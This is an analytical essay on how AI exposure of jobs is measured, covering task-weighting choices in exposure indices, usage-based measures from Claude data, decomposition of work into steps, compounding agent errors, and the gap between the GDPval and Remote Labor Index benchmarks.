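Both 2023 forecasts are now out of date. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. AI Impacts has since begun a fourth edition of the survey, according to the same essay. If AI Impacts keeps the two questions unchanged, the results will show whether the gap has persisted through the rapid progress since 2023. To explain the gap, AI Impacts would also need to ask respondents what they take a task to be.

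In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a standing panel updated forecasts about AGI that it had first made in the summer of 2025. Asking the same panel again makes it easier to separate changes of mind from changes in who took part. The AI Impacts surveys cannot do this as well because each one recruits a new sample.

The newest survey results still depend on what people are asked about. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and staff at the AI company Anthropic. They found that 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic staff, 91% expected the discovery and just over half expected AI to be able to do that much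 of their work. These answers are consistent, because a discovery is a single achievement, while 80% of a job can include many tasks that the discovery doesn't require, such as lifting patients or calming customers. But a newspaper could use the same survey to report either that Americans expect a great deal from AI by 2030 or that they expect very little.

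## An AI exposure index recomputed under different weights

Weights matter when AI can do only some tasks. A forecast of when machines will do every task doesn't need them, because it includes all tasks regardless of size. Economists usually weight a task by its share of costs or working time, since that share determines how much a saving on the task is worth. If invoicing makes up 10% of a firm's costs and software does it for 20% less, the firm's total costs fall by 2%. Splitting invoicing into smaller tasks doesn't change this result, and the same is true when tasks are weighted by hours.

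Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies this reasoning to the whole economy. The paper, which first circulated in 2024, uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in total productivity depends on the share of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on them. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × average cost saving

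Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of tasks are exposed, a quarter of those are profitable to automate, and the saving averages 15%. Productivity then rises by 0.75%. The 20% has to be a share of costs. If the exposed tasks made up 20% of the entries on a list but 40% of costs, the gain would be 1.5%.

The formula works best for small changes, because once a firm has made a task cheaper, that task makes up a smaller share of its costs, and a further saving of the same percentage is worth less. The formula also leaves out any gain from reorganising the work rather than doing the same tasks more cheaply.

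### The 2023 benchmark

The most widely used exposure ratings come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to sort O*NET tasks into four classes. Each class has a score from 0 to 1.

| Class | Can AI halve the time at equal quality? | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | no | 0 |
| E1 | yes, with a general-purpose AI system alone | 1 |
| E2 | only with additional software built around it | 0.5 |
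| E3 | only with the ability to handle images | 0.5 |

The ratings were based on an AI system that could read at most 2,000 words at a time and had no access to recent facts. According to Mouchel and colleagues, researchers were still using them in 2026, partly because nobody had designed the measurement to be repeated.

Eloundou and colleagues gave core tasks extra weight, but they also tried weighting all tasks equally and reported that the results can depend on this choice. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) instead weight each task by its estimated share of working time. They convert O*NET's frequency answers into times per year, from 1 for the rarest tasks to 2,080 for hourly ones, and average over all workers, counting those who never do the task as zero. They then divide each task's average by the total for the occupation to get its share. A task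 that workers do 780 times a year therefore gets three times the weight of one they do 260 times.

This method assumes that every occurrence of every task in an occupation takes equally long. To test the assumption, Bouquet and Sheffi doubled the length of all non-routine tasks, and the original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they made non-routine tasks five times as long, the original shares explained 56%. They argue that frequency matters more than duration because it varies about two-thousandfold, while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. But a rare task such as preparing an annual budget can take more than ten times as long as a common one, and lengthening all non-routine tasks by the same factor can't show how much such cases matter.

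They then divide each occupation's hours and pay among its tasks in these proportions and add up the results for the US workforce. The first column below, from Mouchel and colleagues, counts each task once and covers a somewhat different set of tasks from the other two columns.

| 2023 rating | Share of listed tasks | Share of labor | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | 45% | 43% | 34% |
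| Exposed to AI alone | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Exposed with extra software | 41% | 42% | 51% |

Counting tasks equally and weighting them by labor give almost the same national totals, but the two methods can differ widely for a single occupation. Equal counting probably overstates exposure in some occupations and understates it in others, so the errors partly cancel. Weighting by wages makes a bigger difference. In Acemoglu's formula, replacing 42% with 51% would raise the estimated gain by about a fifth.

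That difference comes entirely from differences in pay between occupations. Within an occupation, the method prices every hour the same, so an hour a lawyer spends filing costs as much as an hour in court. The law firm does pay that much now, but a firm that could hire a clerk to do the filing would save less by automating it.

### How the 2026 index works

Mouchel and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) from six developers. Each one sorted all of O*NET's occupation-task pairs into the same four classes. The instructions described a 2026 AI agent that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software, but has no special access to a company's internal systems. A task's score is the average of the credits from the seven models, and an occupation's score is the time-weighted sum:

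occupation score = sum over its tasks of (share of working time × task score)

The time shares come from Bouquet and Sheffi. The result measures how much AI could speed up the work, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean AI could take over 60% of the job.

Suppose workers in an occupation spend 20% of their time on tasks that AI can speed up on its own, 50% on tasks that it can speed up only with extra software, and 30% on tasks that it can't speed up enough to count. If *δ* is the credit for tasks that need extra software, the occupation scores 0.2 + 0.5*δ*. It scores 0.45 with the usual credit of 0.5, and 0.575 with a credit of 0.75. Mouchel and colleagues count the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, so the count includes everyone in this occupation when the credit is above 0.6.

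A calibrated version weights the seven models so that their combined scores fit the recorded use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as closely as possible, instead of counting the models equally.

### Credit for software that does not exist yet

The number of workers in occupations with an exposure index above 0.5 depends heavily on how much credit the index gives to tasks that need extra software or image tools. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the number of workers, shown here in millions of US workers, for five values of that credit.

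| Credit | 2023 benchmark | 2026 index, models weighted equally | 2026 index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The benchmark total grows more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom, and the calibrated total grows about fivefold. With no credit for missing software, the calibrated index puts more workers above 0.5 than the benchmark does, but with full credit it puts 29 million fewer there. Whether the new ratings raise or lower measured exposure therefore depends on how much credit missing software gets.

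The benchmark is more sensitive to the weights because it places 41% of tasks in the classes that depend on extra software or images. The newer models, when given evidence about each task, place only 12% to 24% in those classes. Six of the seven also class more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did. An agent that can use a browser and a spreadsheet can do some of the tasks that required special software in 2023.

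When the credit rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the employment-weighted average benchmark score rises about 40%, from 0.249 to 0.352. The number of workers above the 0.5 threshold more than triples, largely because many of them are in occupations that had scored just below it.

The credit an index gives unbuilt software should depend on the question being asked. An agency deciding whom to retrain this year has reason to give such software little credit, while a college planning a ten-year programme has reason to give it more. Mouchel and colleagues call the credit a normative choice that no data can settle. That is true of choosing the question, but once the question is chosen, data can help set the credit. The college could estimate how likely the software for each task is to arrive within ten years, and use that probability as the credit.

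Giving the whole class a single credit also hides differences within it. Among the tasks that the benchmark rates as needing extra software, the calibrated index moves some up to direct exposure and others down to no exposure. Claude use appears for 26.2% of the tasks that moved up and 12.5% of those that moved down.

### Evidence, workplace facts and bottlenecks

What the models read before rating a task also changed the totals. In the full version of the index, each model received up to five relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, and six O*NET facts about the workplace. It also had to split the task into two to five subtasks and give the whole task the label of whichever part takes up most of the time. Mouchel and colleagues ran the ratings again without these additions. With the usual credit of 0.5, the counts in millions of workers were:

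| What the models received | Models weighted equally | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Task and occupation only | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| Evidence, workplace facts and bottleneck procedure added | 39.0 | 30.1 |

The additions cut the uncalibrated count by 30 million workers, from 53% of the workforce to 30%. In the calibrated version, they moved 136 occupations below 0.5 and none above it.

The experiment can't show which addition had this effect, because Mouchel and colleagues added or removed all three together. The bottleneck procedure is a plausible cause, since it stops a short piece of writing from making a long physical task count as exposed. But the general instructions in both versions already told the models to focus on a task's main bottleneck, so the procedure added only the requirement to divide the task first. Testing the additions one at a time would show which was responsible.

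The bottleneck rule makes the division of work into tasks matter more. One O*NET task for chemistry teachers is to prepare and deliver lectures. Its calibrated score is zero, presumably because delivery is in person, yet people use Claude for this task. If O*NET listed preparation separately, preparation might well count as directly exposed.

A lower count isn't necessarily more accurate. Mouchel and colleagues tested how well the scores separated non-physical tasks from physical ones, using labels from another study. In a random pair of one physical and one non-physical task, the equally weighted models scored the non-physical task higher about 92% of the time without the additions and 89% with them, counting ties as half. But the additions raised the correlation between occupation scores and recorded Claude use from 0.60 to 0.66.

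Calibration lowers the count because about 92% of the tasks have no recorded Claude use, so the best fit gives the most weight to the model with the lowest scores, which has little to do with what AI can do. That model, Qwen3, received 51% of the weight, and two of the seven models received none. The procedure already gives less influence to unused tasks that the models score as exposed. When Mouchel and colleagues removed this adjustment, Qwen3's weight rose to 61% and the count fell from 30.1 million to 26.2 million.

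### What happens to the ranking

The order of occupations is more stable than the number of occupations above a threshold. Mouchel and colleagues compared the calibrated index with the benchmark using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two lists have the same order. The correlation was 0.92 when the credit for missing software was 0.5 or more, and 0.86 when it was 0.25. A researcher who needs only a rough ordering of occupations can therefore use either measure.

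When only direct exposure counts, and tasks that need extra software get zero credit, the rank correlation drops to 0.54, because the two measures differ on which tasks AI can already speed up alone. Only 35% of the tasks that the benchmark puts in this class stay there in the calibrated index, and most of the tasks the calibrated index puts there are ones the benchmark classed as needing extra software.

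Even a correlation of 0.92 leaves room for large changes in single occupations. With a credit of 0.5, these were among the biggest:

| Occupation | 2023 benchmark | 2026 index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Paralegals, analysts and pediatricians score almost the same on the benchmark but are near opposite ends of the newer index. This difference would matter a great deal to a student choosing between law and medicine.

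Switching from the benchmark to the calibrated index lowers the share of workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 from 4.7% to 0.5% among the lowest-paid fifth, and raises it from 34.2% to 38.4% among the highest-paid fifth. A retraining programme that used this threshold would therefore select fewer low-paid workers and more high-paid ones. The gap in average scores between the two groups hardly changes, from 0.32 to 0.33, because both averages fall by similar amounts.

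Other comparisons support the link between exposure and pay more than they support the exact ranking of occupations. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, reviewed many exposure measures and found that they converge in rating high-wage jobs as more exposed. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared seven measures and found that they disagreed markedly about individual occupations, though higher exposure went with higher salaries in all those published since 2020. They averaged five of the measures to get a steadier estimate. Averaging helps if the errors are unrelated, but several measures rely on the same 2023 ratings and would share any mistakes in them.

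The ranking also changes with the country. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to rate O*NET tasks for automation of any kind under the conditions of 124 economies. The median rank correlation with the US order of occupations was 0.95 in high-income countries. It was lower in low-income countries, at 0.76, because a task that software can do in an American office may still depend on paper records elsewhere.

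### Weighting by observed use

Another way to decide how much a task counts is to look at whether people use AI for it. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, do this with records of how people use Claude. A task counts only if it passes two filters: at least 100 recorded work-related uses, and a benchmark score of at least 0.5. Its score is then

task score = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of use that is automated

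A task that people always do with Claude scores 0.5, and one that they hand over completely scores 1. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by estimated working time. Claude produced the time estimates, according to Mouchel and colleagues.

Scores on the usage measure are far below the ratings of what AI could do. In computing and mathematical occupations, the ratings cover 94% of the work and the usage measure covers 33%. Computer programmers have the highest usage score, 75%, while 30% of US workers are in occupations that score zero. Of the 16,956 tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to the usage data, only 7.6% score above zero.

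A zero may mean that AI can't help, that employers haven't adopted it, or that workers use another product, as lawyers with specialised legal software do. Massenkoff and McCrory found no Claude use for authorising drug refills, for example, though the benchmark rates that task as fully exposed. The second filter also removes any use of Claude for tasks that the benchmark rates as unexposed. These tasks account for only about 3% of use, but removing them means that the usage data can't be used to find where the benchmark is too low.

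The minimum of 100 uses makes the measure depend on how finely O*NET divides the work. Suppose people use Claude 150 times to draft letters. This meets the minimum if O*NET lists drafting letters as one task, but if it lists three kinds of letter, with 50 uses each, all three score zero. Massenkoff and McCrory divide the recorded uses among tasks with very similar wording, which could have the same effect if they apply the minimum afterwards. Weighting the tasks by time doesn't correct this, because their scores are already zero.

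The choice of weights matters less than the filters. Steele and Cruz note that, according to Massenkoff and McCrory, the occupation scores are insensitive to the time weights. This is partly because so many tasks score zero, and an occupation whose tasks all score zero will score zero under any weights. Massenkoff and McCrory also report very high rank correlations when they change other details, such as how much extra weight to give automated use.

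Some evidence suggests that observed use adds information. For every 10 percentage points of additional coverage, the US government's projection of an occupation's employment growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower. The benchmark alone shows no such relationship. But the effect is slight, and it shows agreement with government forecasts rather than actual job losses.

Exposure ratings match observed use more closely when researchers compare them across broader categories of work. Mouchel and colleagues found a correlation between the benchmark and the usage measure of 0.64 across 756 occupations and 0.87 across 22 broad groups of occupations. The match is much weaker for single tasks. When two tasks both pass the benchmark filter but only one has recorded use, the benchmark gives the used task the higher score 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance.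 The calibrated index does so 64% of the time.

Garg and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested whether people use Claude relatively more for an activity in countries where that activity's exposure rating is higher. On a standardised scale, the association was about 0.02 for individual tasks and 0.19 for general work activities. Averaging removes many of the errors in single ratings and leaves broad differences, such as that between office work and manual work. A trade union can therefore use the ratings to compare clerical jobs with construction jobs, but a bookkeeper deciding which tasks to hand over to AI would do better to try AI on them.

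## Dividing work activities into single steps

Exposure ratings predict AI use poorly for single tasks, possibly because one task can contain very different kinds of work. A plumber who repairs a burst pipe takes the call, finds the leak, cuts out the damaged section and collects payment. A language model could help with the call and the payment but not with the cutting. To study units of work smaller than tasks, Gao and Huang used language models to divide 1,961 of O*NET's detailed work activities into 15,817 steps, about eight per activity.

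### How the models divided the work

Four open-weight models each drafted a sequence of steps for each of the 2,087 detailed activities. Each model then read the four drafts and wrote a combined version, and the four voted on which version was best. At least three agreed on 1,564 activities. Three stronger models voted on another 502, and at least two of them agreed on 397. Gao and Huang dropped the remaining 126 activities, whose average exposure was close to that of the others.

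Software then grouped the steps by the similarity of their descriptions and merged the groups into seven classes, without using exposure scores. The classes are locating and supplying things, physical execution with tools, repetition, diagnostic analysis, verification and reporting, personal service, and planning and design. In the plumber's job, finding the leak is diagnostic analysis and testing the repair is verification. About 36% of the steps, such as reviewing a document, were too general to fit any class.

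The exposure scores are for whole activities rather than single steps. They come from an earlier paper in which Gao and Huang combined ratings of what AI could technically do with ratings of the business risk. Under their scoring, a high risk rules out automation however capable the technology is. Each activity was put in the class that had the largest share of its steps, or in a mixed group if no class had at least 40%.

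Activities dominated by physical execution with tools had a mean score of 0.054, and those dominated by planning and design had a mean of 0.499. The means of the other groups fell between these two and spanned only 0.107. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.445 between the highest and lowest groups. When Gao and Huang shuffled the activities into random groups of the same sizes 20,000 times, the gap averaged 0.074 and never reached 0.445.

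Frey and Osborne's 2013 ratings reverse the two extremes, with a mean of 0.70 for physical execution and 0.29 for planning and design. This is partly because the 2013 ratings included robots, while the newer ones mostly concern generative AI.

### From seven classes to twelve

Gao and Huang also divided the same steps into twelve classes. This split diagnostic analysis into three classes, with mean scores ranging from 0.031 for monitoring physical equipment to 0.604 for analysing data. That range is wider than the gap between the highest and lowest classes in the seven-class version. The software had grouped these activities together because their descriptions use similar words, such as "inspect", "examine" and "review". With seven classes, a technician who inspects boilers and an analyst who examines sales figures would both seem to do moderately exposed work.

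Gao and Huang chose seven classes because finer divisions seemed to add little to the overall picture. But with fifteen classes, data analysis replaces planning and design at the top, and equipment monitoring replaces physical execution at the bottom. The gap between top and bottom also grows, from 0.45 with seven classes to 0.57. Some growth is expected because when a group is split, at least one part has an average at least as high as the whole group's, and at least one has an average at least as low. It is therefore safer to conclude that two extremes exist than to say which work they contain.

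### What the human audit checked

Without seeing the automatic labels, three people sorted 150 steps into four types: language, perception, physical action and work that needs a human. Their agreement with one another was 0.90, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with the automatic labels was only 0.63. Gao and Huang therefore trust the automatic labels for whole classes but not for single steps.

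The same people rated how well the models had divided 79 activities, giving average scores of 4.98 out of 5 for completeness and 4.63 for faithfulness. They noticed that the models sometimes turned an activity such as planning into carrying out the plan, and sometimes added filler steps. Easy filler would raise an AI system's score on any measure that counts steps.

No one who does these jobs helped write or rate the steps, so the list shows how people describe work rather than how they do it. Work that is hard to describe as a sequence, such as staying alert for hours, is probably underrepresented. The steps are also not weighted by time, so collecting the plumber's payment counts as much as replacing the pipe. Each exposure score covers a whole activity, so the study cannot show which steps within an activity AI can do.

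### Subtasks with time shares

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, rate the parts themselves and give each part a share of the time. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 divide 19,281 O*NET tasks into 99,157 subtasks, about five per task. Three models from different companies then rated every subtask at four stages of AI, from machine learning before chatbots to today's agents. For one task, preparing a tax return, Claude gave these ratings for agents:

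| Subtask | Share of time | Time AI could save | Can AI complete it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20% | 50% | yes |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 60% | yes |
| Enter data into tax software | 20% | 70% | yes |
| Review the return | 15% | 65% | yes |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | 30% | no |
| Authorise the return | 8% | 35% | no |

AI can complete four of the six subtasks (67%) alone, but those four take up 80% of the time. A third rating measures whether people keep an advantage over AI, and the task's exposure score is the average of all three ratings. Claude's ratings give a score of 72 when the subtasks are weighted by time, and would give 62 if they were weighted equally.

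Dominski and colleagues also asked the three models to rate each task as a whole. Only the division of the work changed, but all three models gave agents lower average scores out of 100.

| Model | Rated by subtask | Rated as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 40.9 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.7 | 33.7 |

A model that judges a whole task may mark it down heavily for one part that AI cannot do, whereas averaging over subtasks limits the loss to that part's share of the time. (The 2026 exposure index also splits tasks, but gives the whole task the label of whichever part takes longest.)

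It is not clear which method is more accurate. Dominski and colleagues compared the rise in exposure up to reasoning models with workers' reports of using AI in 141 occupations. The correlation was 0.74 for the subtask method and slightly lower, 0.70, for the whole-task method. Agreement among the three models' ratings was slightly higher for whole tasks. The time shares are also one model's estimates, and no worker timed the subtasks.

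### Why success on steps does not add up

AI could score 80% for the tax return and still be unable to file any returns by itself, because it cannot authorise them. Even when AI can attempt every step, it completes the whole activity less often than it succeeds at the individual steps.

Suppose an activity has eight steps, a system succeeds at each one 95% of the time, and a failure at any step spoils the result. If the failures are independent, the system completes the activity about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). In general, a system that succeeds at each of *n* steps with probability *p* completes the activity with probability *pⁿ*. To complete all eight steps 95% of the time, the system would need to succeed at each one about 99.4% of the time.

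The success rate per step also depends on how finely an analyst divides the work. Here the system and its results on the whole activity stay the same:

| Number of equal steps | Success on each step | Success on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.3% | 66% |
| 8 | 95.0% | 66% |
| 16 | 97.5% | 66% |

With a pass mark of 95%, the system fails all four large steps but passes all sixteen small ones. A report that AI "passes every step" may therefore reflect the size of the steps more than the quality of the work.

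**Correlated failures** can raise or lower the 66% expected when steps fail independently. If all eight steps fail in the same 5% of cases, for example because of an unfamiliar file format, the system completes the whole activity in the other 95%. If no case contains more than one failure, the eight 5% failure rates add up to 40%, and the system completes only 60%. Eight step scores of 95% are therefore compatible with any completion rate from 60% to 95%.

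**Error recovery** raises the chance of completing the whole task. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 613 pairs of errors made by AI agents. The agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors, and from 76.0% when both errors were the same type. If the system in the example fixed 56.8% of its errors, its effective success rate per step would be 97.8%, and it would complete the whole task about 84% of the time. But an agent that fixes one error can still fail because of another.

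A person who corrects their mistakes can complete an activity more often than a system that is more accurate at each step. Suppose an activity has eight steps, and a person gets each step right at the first attempt 90% of the time but notices and fixes nine in ten mistakes. That person completes the activity 92% of the time, while a system that gets each step right 95% of the time but never notices a mistake completes it 66% of the time. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that people can recover from compounding errors because they monitor their own work, even when they are weaker than a machine at the individual subtasks.

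*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which agents often missed such chances. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures don't measure how often agents recover in general.

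A step may also be harder inside a long task than by itself. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, asked two open models for shorter sequences and for sequences twice as long that began with the same steps. In all four experiments, the models were less accurate on those first steps in the longer version. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes instead, from three areas where agents already work, that agents do not make more mistakes on long tasks but rarely catch an early one. Zhao used an artificial task, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary work. Where it does occur, steps that score 95% separately will each score lower within a long task, and the overall result could fall below even the 60% given above.

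Researchers have also used results on tasks of different lengths to test whether the success rates of single steps multiply. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a constant failure rate could explain how agents' success fell as tasks got longer. Success would fall this way if tasks consisted of many steps in sequence. Mineault and colleagues found that, for models since GPT-4, success falls more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies, and Zhao reports that Ord has since abandoned the idea.

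Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce this pattern even if agents don't become more reliable as they work through a task. Suppose half of all tasks have steps with a 99% success rate and half have steps with a 90% rate. The average success rate is then 68% for tasks with eight steps and 52% for tasks with sixteen. That 52% is higher than the 46% predicted by squaring 68%, even though the failure rate per step within each task never changes.

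### When one weak part lowers the value of the rest

Economists call this kind of work O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, one failed step ruins the whole product, so making one step more reliable raises the value of improving the others. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the economist David Autor, who argues that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

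Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that automation gives workers more time for the remaining tasks. Suppose a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks and reaches a quality of 0.8 on each. If overall quality is the product of the four, it is 0.41. A machine then takes over two of the tasks and also reaches 0.8 on each. The worker now spends four hours on each of the other two and raises their quality to 0.9. Overall quality rises to 0.52, although the machine does its tasks no better than the worker did.

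Gans and Goldfarb conclude that indices which add up task scores will overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another in this way, and that workers' income can rise under partial automation. Such an index would rate half of this job as exposed, which might suggest that the firm needs half as much labour. Gans and Goldfarb's result depends on workers doing the remaining tasks better when they have more time for them. More time would help someone negotiating a contract more than someone authorising a tax return.

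### Chains of steps handed over together

O-ring production seems to imply that firms should keep AI away from any step it does badly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show why a firm might do the opposite. In their model, a worker can check AI's output after each step or hand over a chain of neighbouring steps and check only the final output. The worker repeats failed attempts, so the expected time is the time for one check divided by the probability of success. In one of their examples, a person is quicker than AI at two of three steps:

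| Step | Time for a person | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

Giving each step to the worker or AI, whichever is quicker, takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 units of time. Giving all three to AI takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6, because the worker makes only the quick check at the end. AI is the quicker choice for only one of the three steps when each is considered separately, yet the firm does best by giving it all three, including one it usually fails.

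The saving depends on two strong assumptions. One is that checking the result of three steps takes no longer than checking the last step alone. If that check took more than about 9 units instead of 4, the chain would be slower than dividing the steps. The other is that each attempt is independent. The chain succeeds only 26% of the time, so the worker needs about four attempts on average. Zhao cites an analysis of repeated runs in which 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. If a chain fails for a reason that recurs, more attempts may not help.

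The order of the steps also matters, and a count of steps doesn't capture it. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. When the two kinds alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 units of time. When the two steps that AI does better are next to each other, the firm can chain them, and the total falls to 24.2. AI then does half of the steps, even though the steps and their success rates are the same.

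Data on the use of Claude fit this account. After accounting for the type of activity, Demirer and colleagues found that a task was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to have recorded AI use if the task just before or after it also had. Among occupations with the same exposure to AI, those whose exposed tasks were more scattered had recorded AI use in a smaller share of tasks. But O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so a language model supplied it. Practitioners' records of business processes also showed AI use in longer runs than chance would produce. Neither source shows that anyone handed neighbouring steps to AI together, since the recorded uses may come from different people.

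### Arranging the work to suit the machine

Firms can also assign the steps a machine does badly to people. Suppose a system succeeds 99% of the time on each of seven steps and 60% of the time on the eighth. Its average score is 94%, but it completes the whole project alone only 56% of the time. If a person does the eighth step without error, the project succeeds 93% of the time. A test of whole projects done by AI alone would give a score of 56%, which understates the system's value to a firm that can divide the work this way.

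Supermarkets split checkout into separate steps when they let customers pay at a machine while a cashier still scanned the goods. *How It's Made* (Combemale, Ales and colleagues, 2021) treats such choices as part of technological change, in which firms decide how to divide production into steps, how fast each step should go, and whether a person or a machine does it. A task list copied from today's jobs can therefore make AI look less useful than it would be once firms reorganised the work.

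Handing a step to someone else can take more time than it saves. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. A lower-paid worker could do it, but finding and instructing one would take longer than wiping the board. They add that AI could make jobs either broader or narrower. If AI removes the need for some skills, one person can cover more of the work, but it can also become cheaper to split the work among several people.

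How much a weak step limits the whole also depends on whether people can move to it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, compares two extremes. If workers can move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones, the extra labour weakens the bottleneck, but if they cannot move, the bottleneck stays. For example, if AI takes over the work of eight of a firm's ten employees and all eight move to the remaining work, five times as many people will be doing it. Clerks might be able to retrain to take client calls, but not to perform surgery.

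Workers may also have reasons to keep doing some steps that AI could do. *Workflows and Automation* considers groups of related tasks in which doing some makes people better at others. Automating the first few tasks adds little or no output, because workers still do some of them to stay good at the tasks that AI cannot do. Automating the rest adds more output. An accountant might keep doing some of the bookkeeping because knowing the entries makes it easier to trace a missing payment.

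## GDPval and the Remote Labor Index: single deliverables and whole projects

Two benchmarks published within weeks of each other in autumn 2025 tested AI on finished pieces of paid work instead of single steps, and their results looked almost contradictory. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compared AI outputs with those of professionals and judged the best model's output at least as good 47.6% of the time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents whole freelance projects, and the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of them.

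### How GDPval works

OpenAI's GDPval covers occupations in the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues chose up to five occupations with the largest total pay, provided that the work was mostly digital. GPT-4o labelled each O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by workers' ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. The 44 chosen occupations range from software developers to concierges, and their workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

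Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote at least 30 tasks per occupation, based on their own past work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The published results cover 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five per occupation.

Other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked the unlabelled products, taking over an hour on average for each comparison. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The graders may sometimes have guessed which product came from an AI, since Grok's name occasionally appeared in its work.

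How much of these occupations GDPval covers depends on whether one counts generalized activities or tasks. Its 220 tasks involve 26 of O*NET's 41 generalized activities (63%), but only 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues counted (14%).

### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika and colleagues, at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of their projects from freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Clients had already paid for most of them. Each of the 240 projects has a brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

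One project is for an apartment. The client wants three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts, four technical plans (for lighting, electrical equipment, floor finishes and the toilet) and a clean computer drawing of the existing floor plan. An agent has to deliver all of this to pass.

Evaluators judge the AI's work as a "reasonable client" would. The work passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and such a client would accept it. If the professional's version has small flaws, the evaluators allow similar flaws in the AI's. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. The best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 passed 1.7%.

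### Where the gap came from

The best scores on the two tests belong to different systems, but GPT-5 was tested on both and shows a similar gap. It had a 39% win rate on GDPval and scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. The tests differ in how they divide work into tasks, but they also differ in other ways.

| Difference | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | Concerns task boundaries? |
|---|---|---|---|
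| Median length | 5 hours | 11.5 hours | yes |
| What must be right | usually one file | everything the client ordered | yes |
| Instructions | full context supplied | full brief supplied | yes, but similar in both |
| Kinds of work | professional and office work | mainly design, video, audio, architecture and games | no |
| File formats | many, often office documents | many more, including 3D models | no |
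| Human comparison | one professional's work | one professional's work | no |
| Agreement between judges | 71% | 94% | no |

The apartment project contains 14 pieces of work. A system that did 12 of them well would score 86% if each piece were a separate task, but it would fail if the project were graded as a whole. In practice, 36% of the AI deliverables that Mazeika and colleagues analysed were incomplete or malformed.

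A later test found a similar gap between performance on parts of a task and on the whole. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output.

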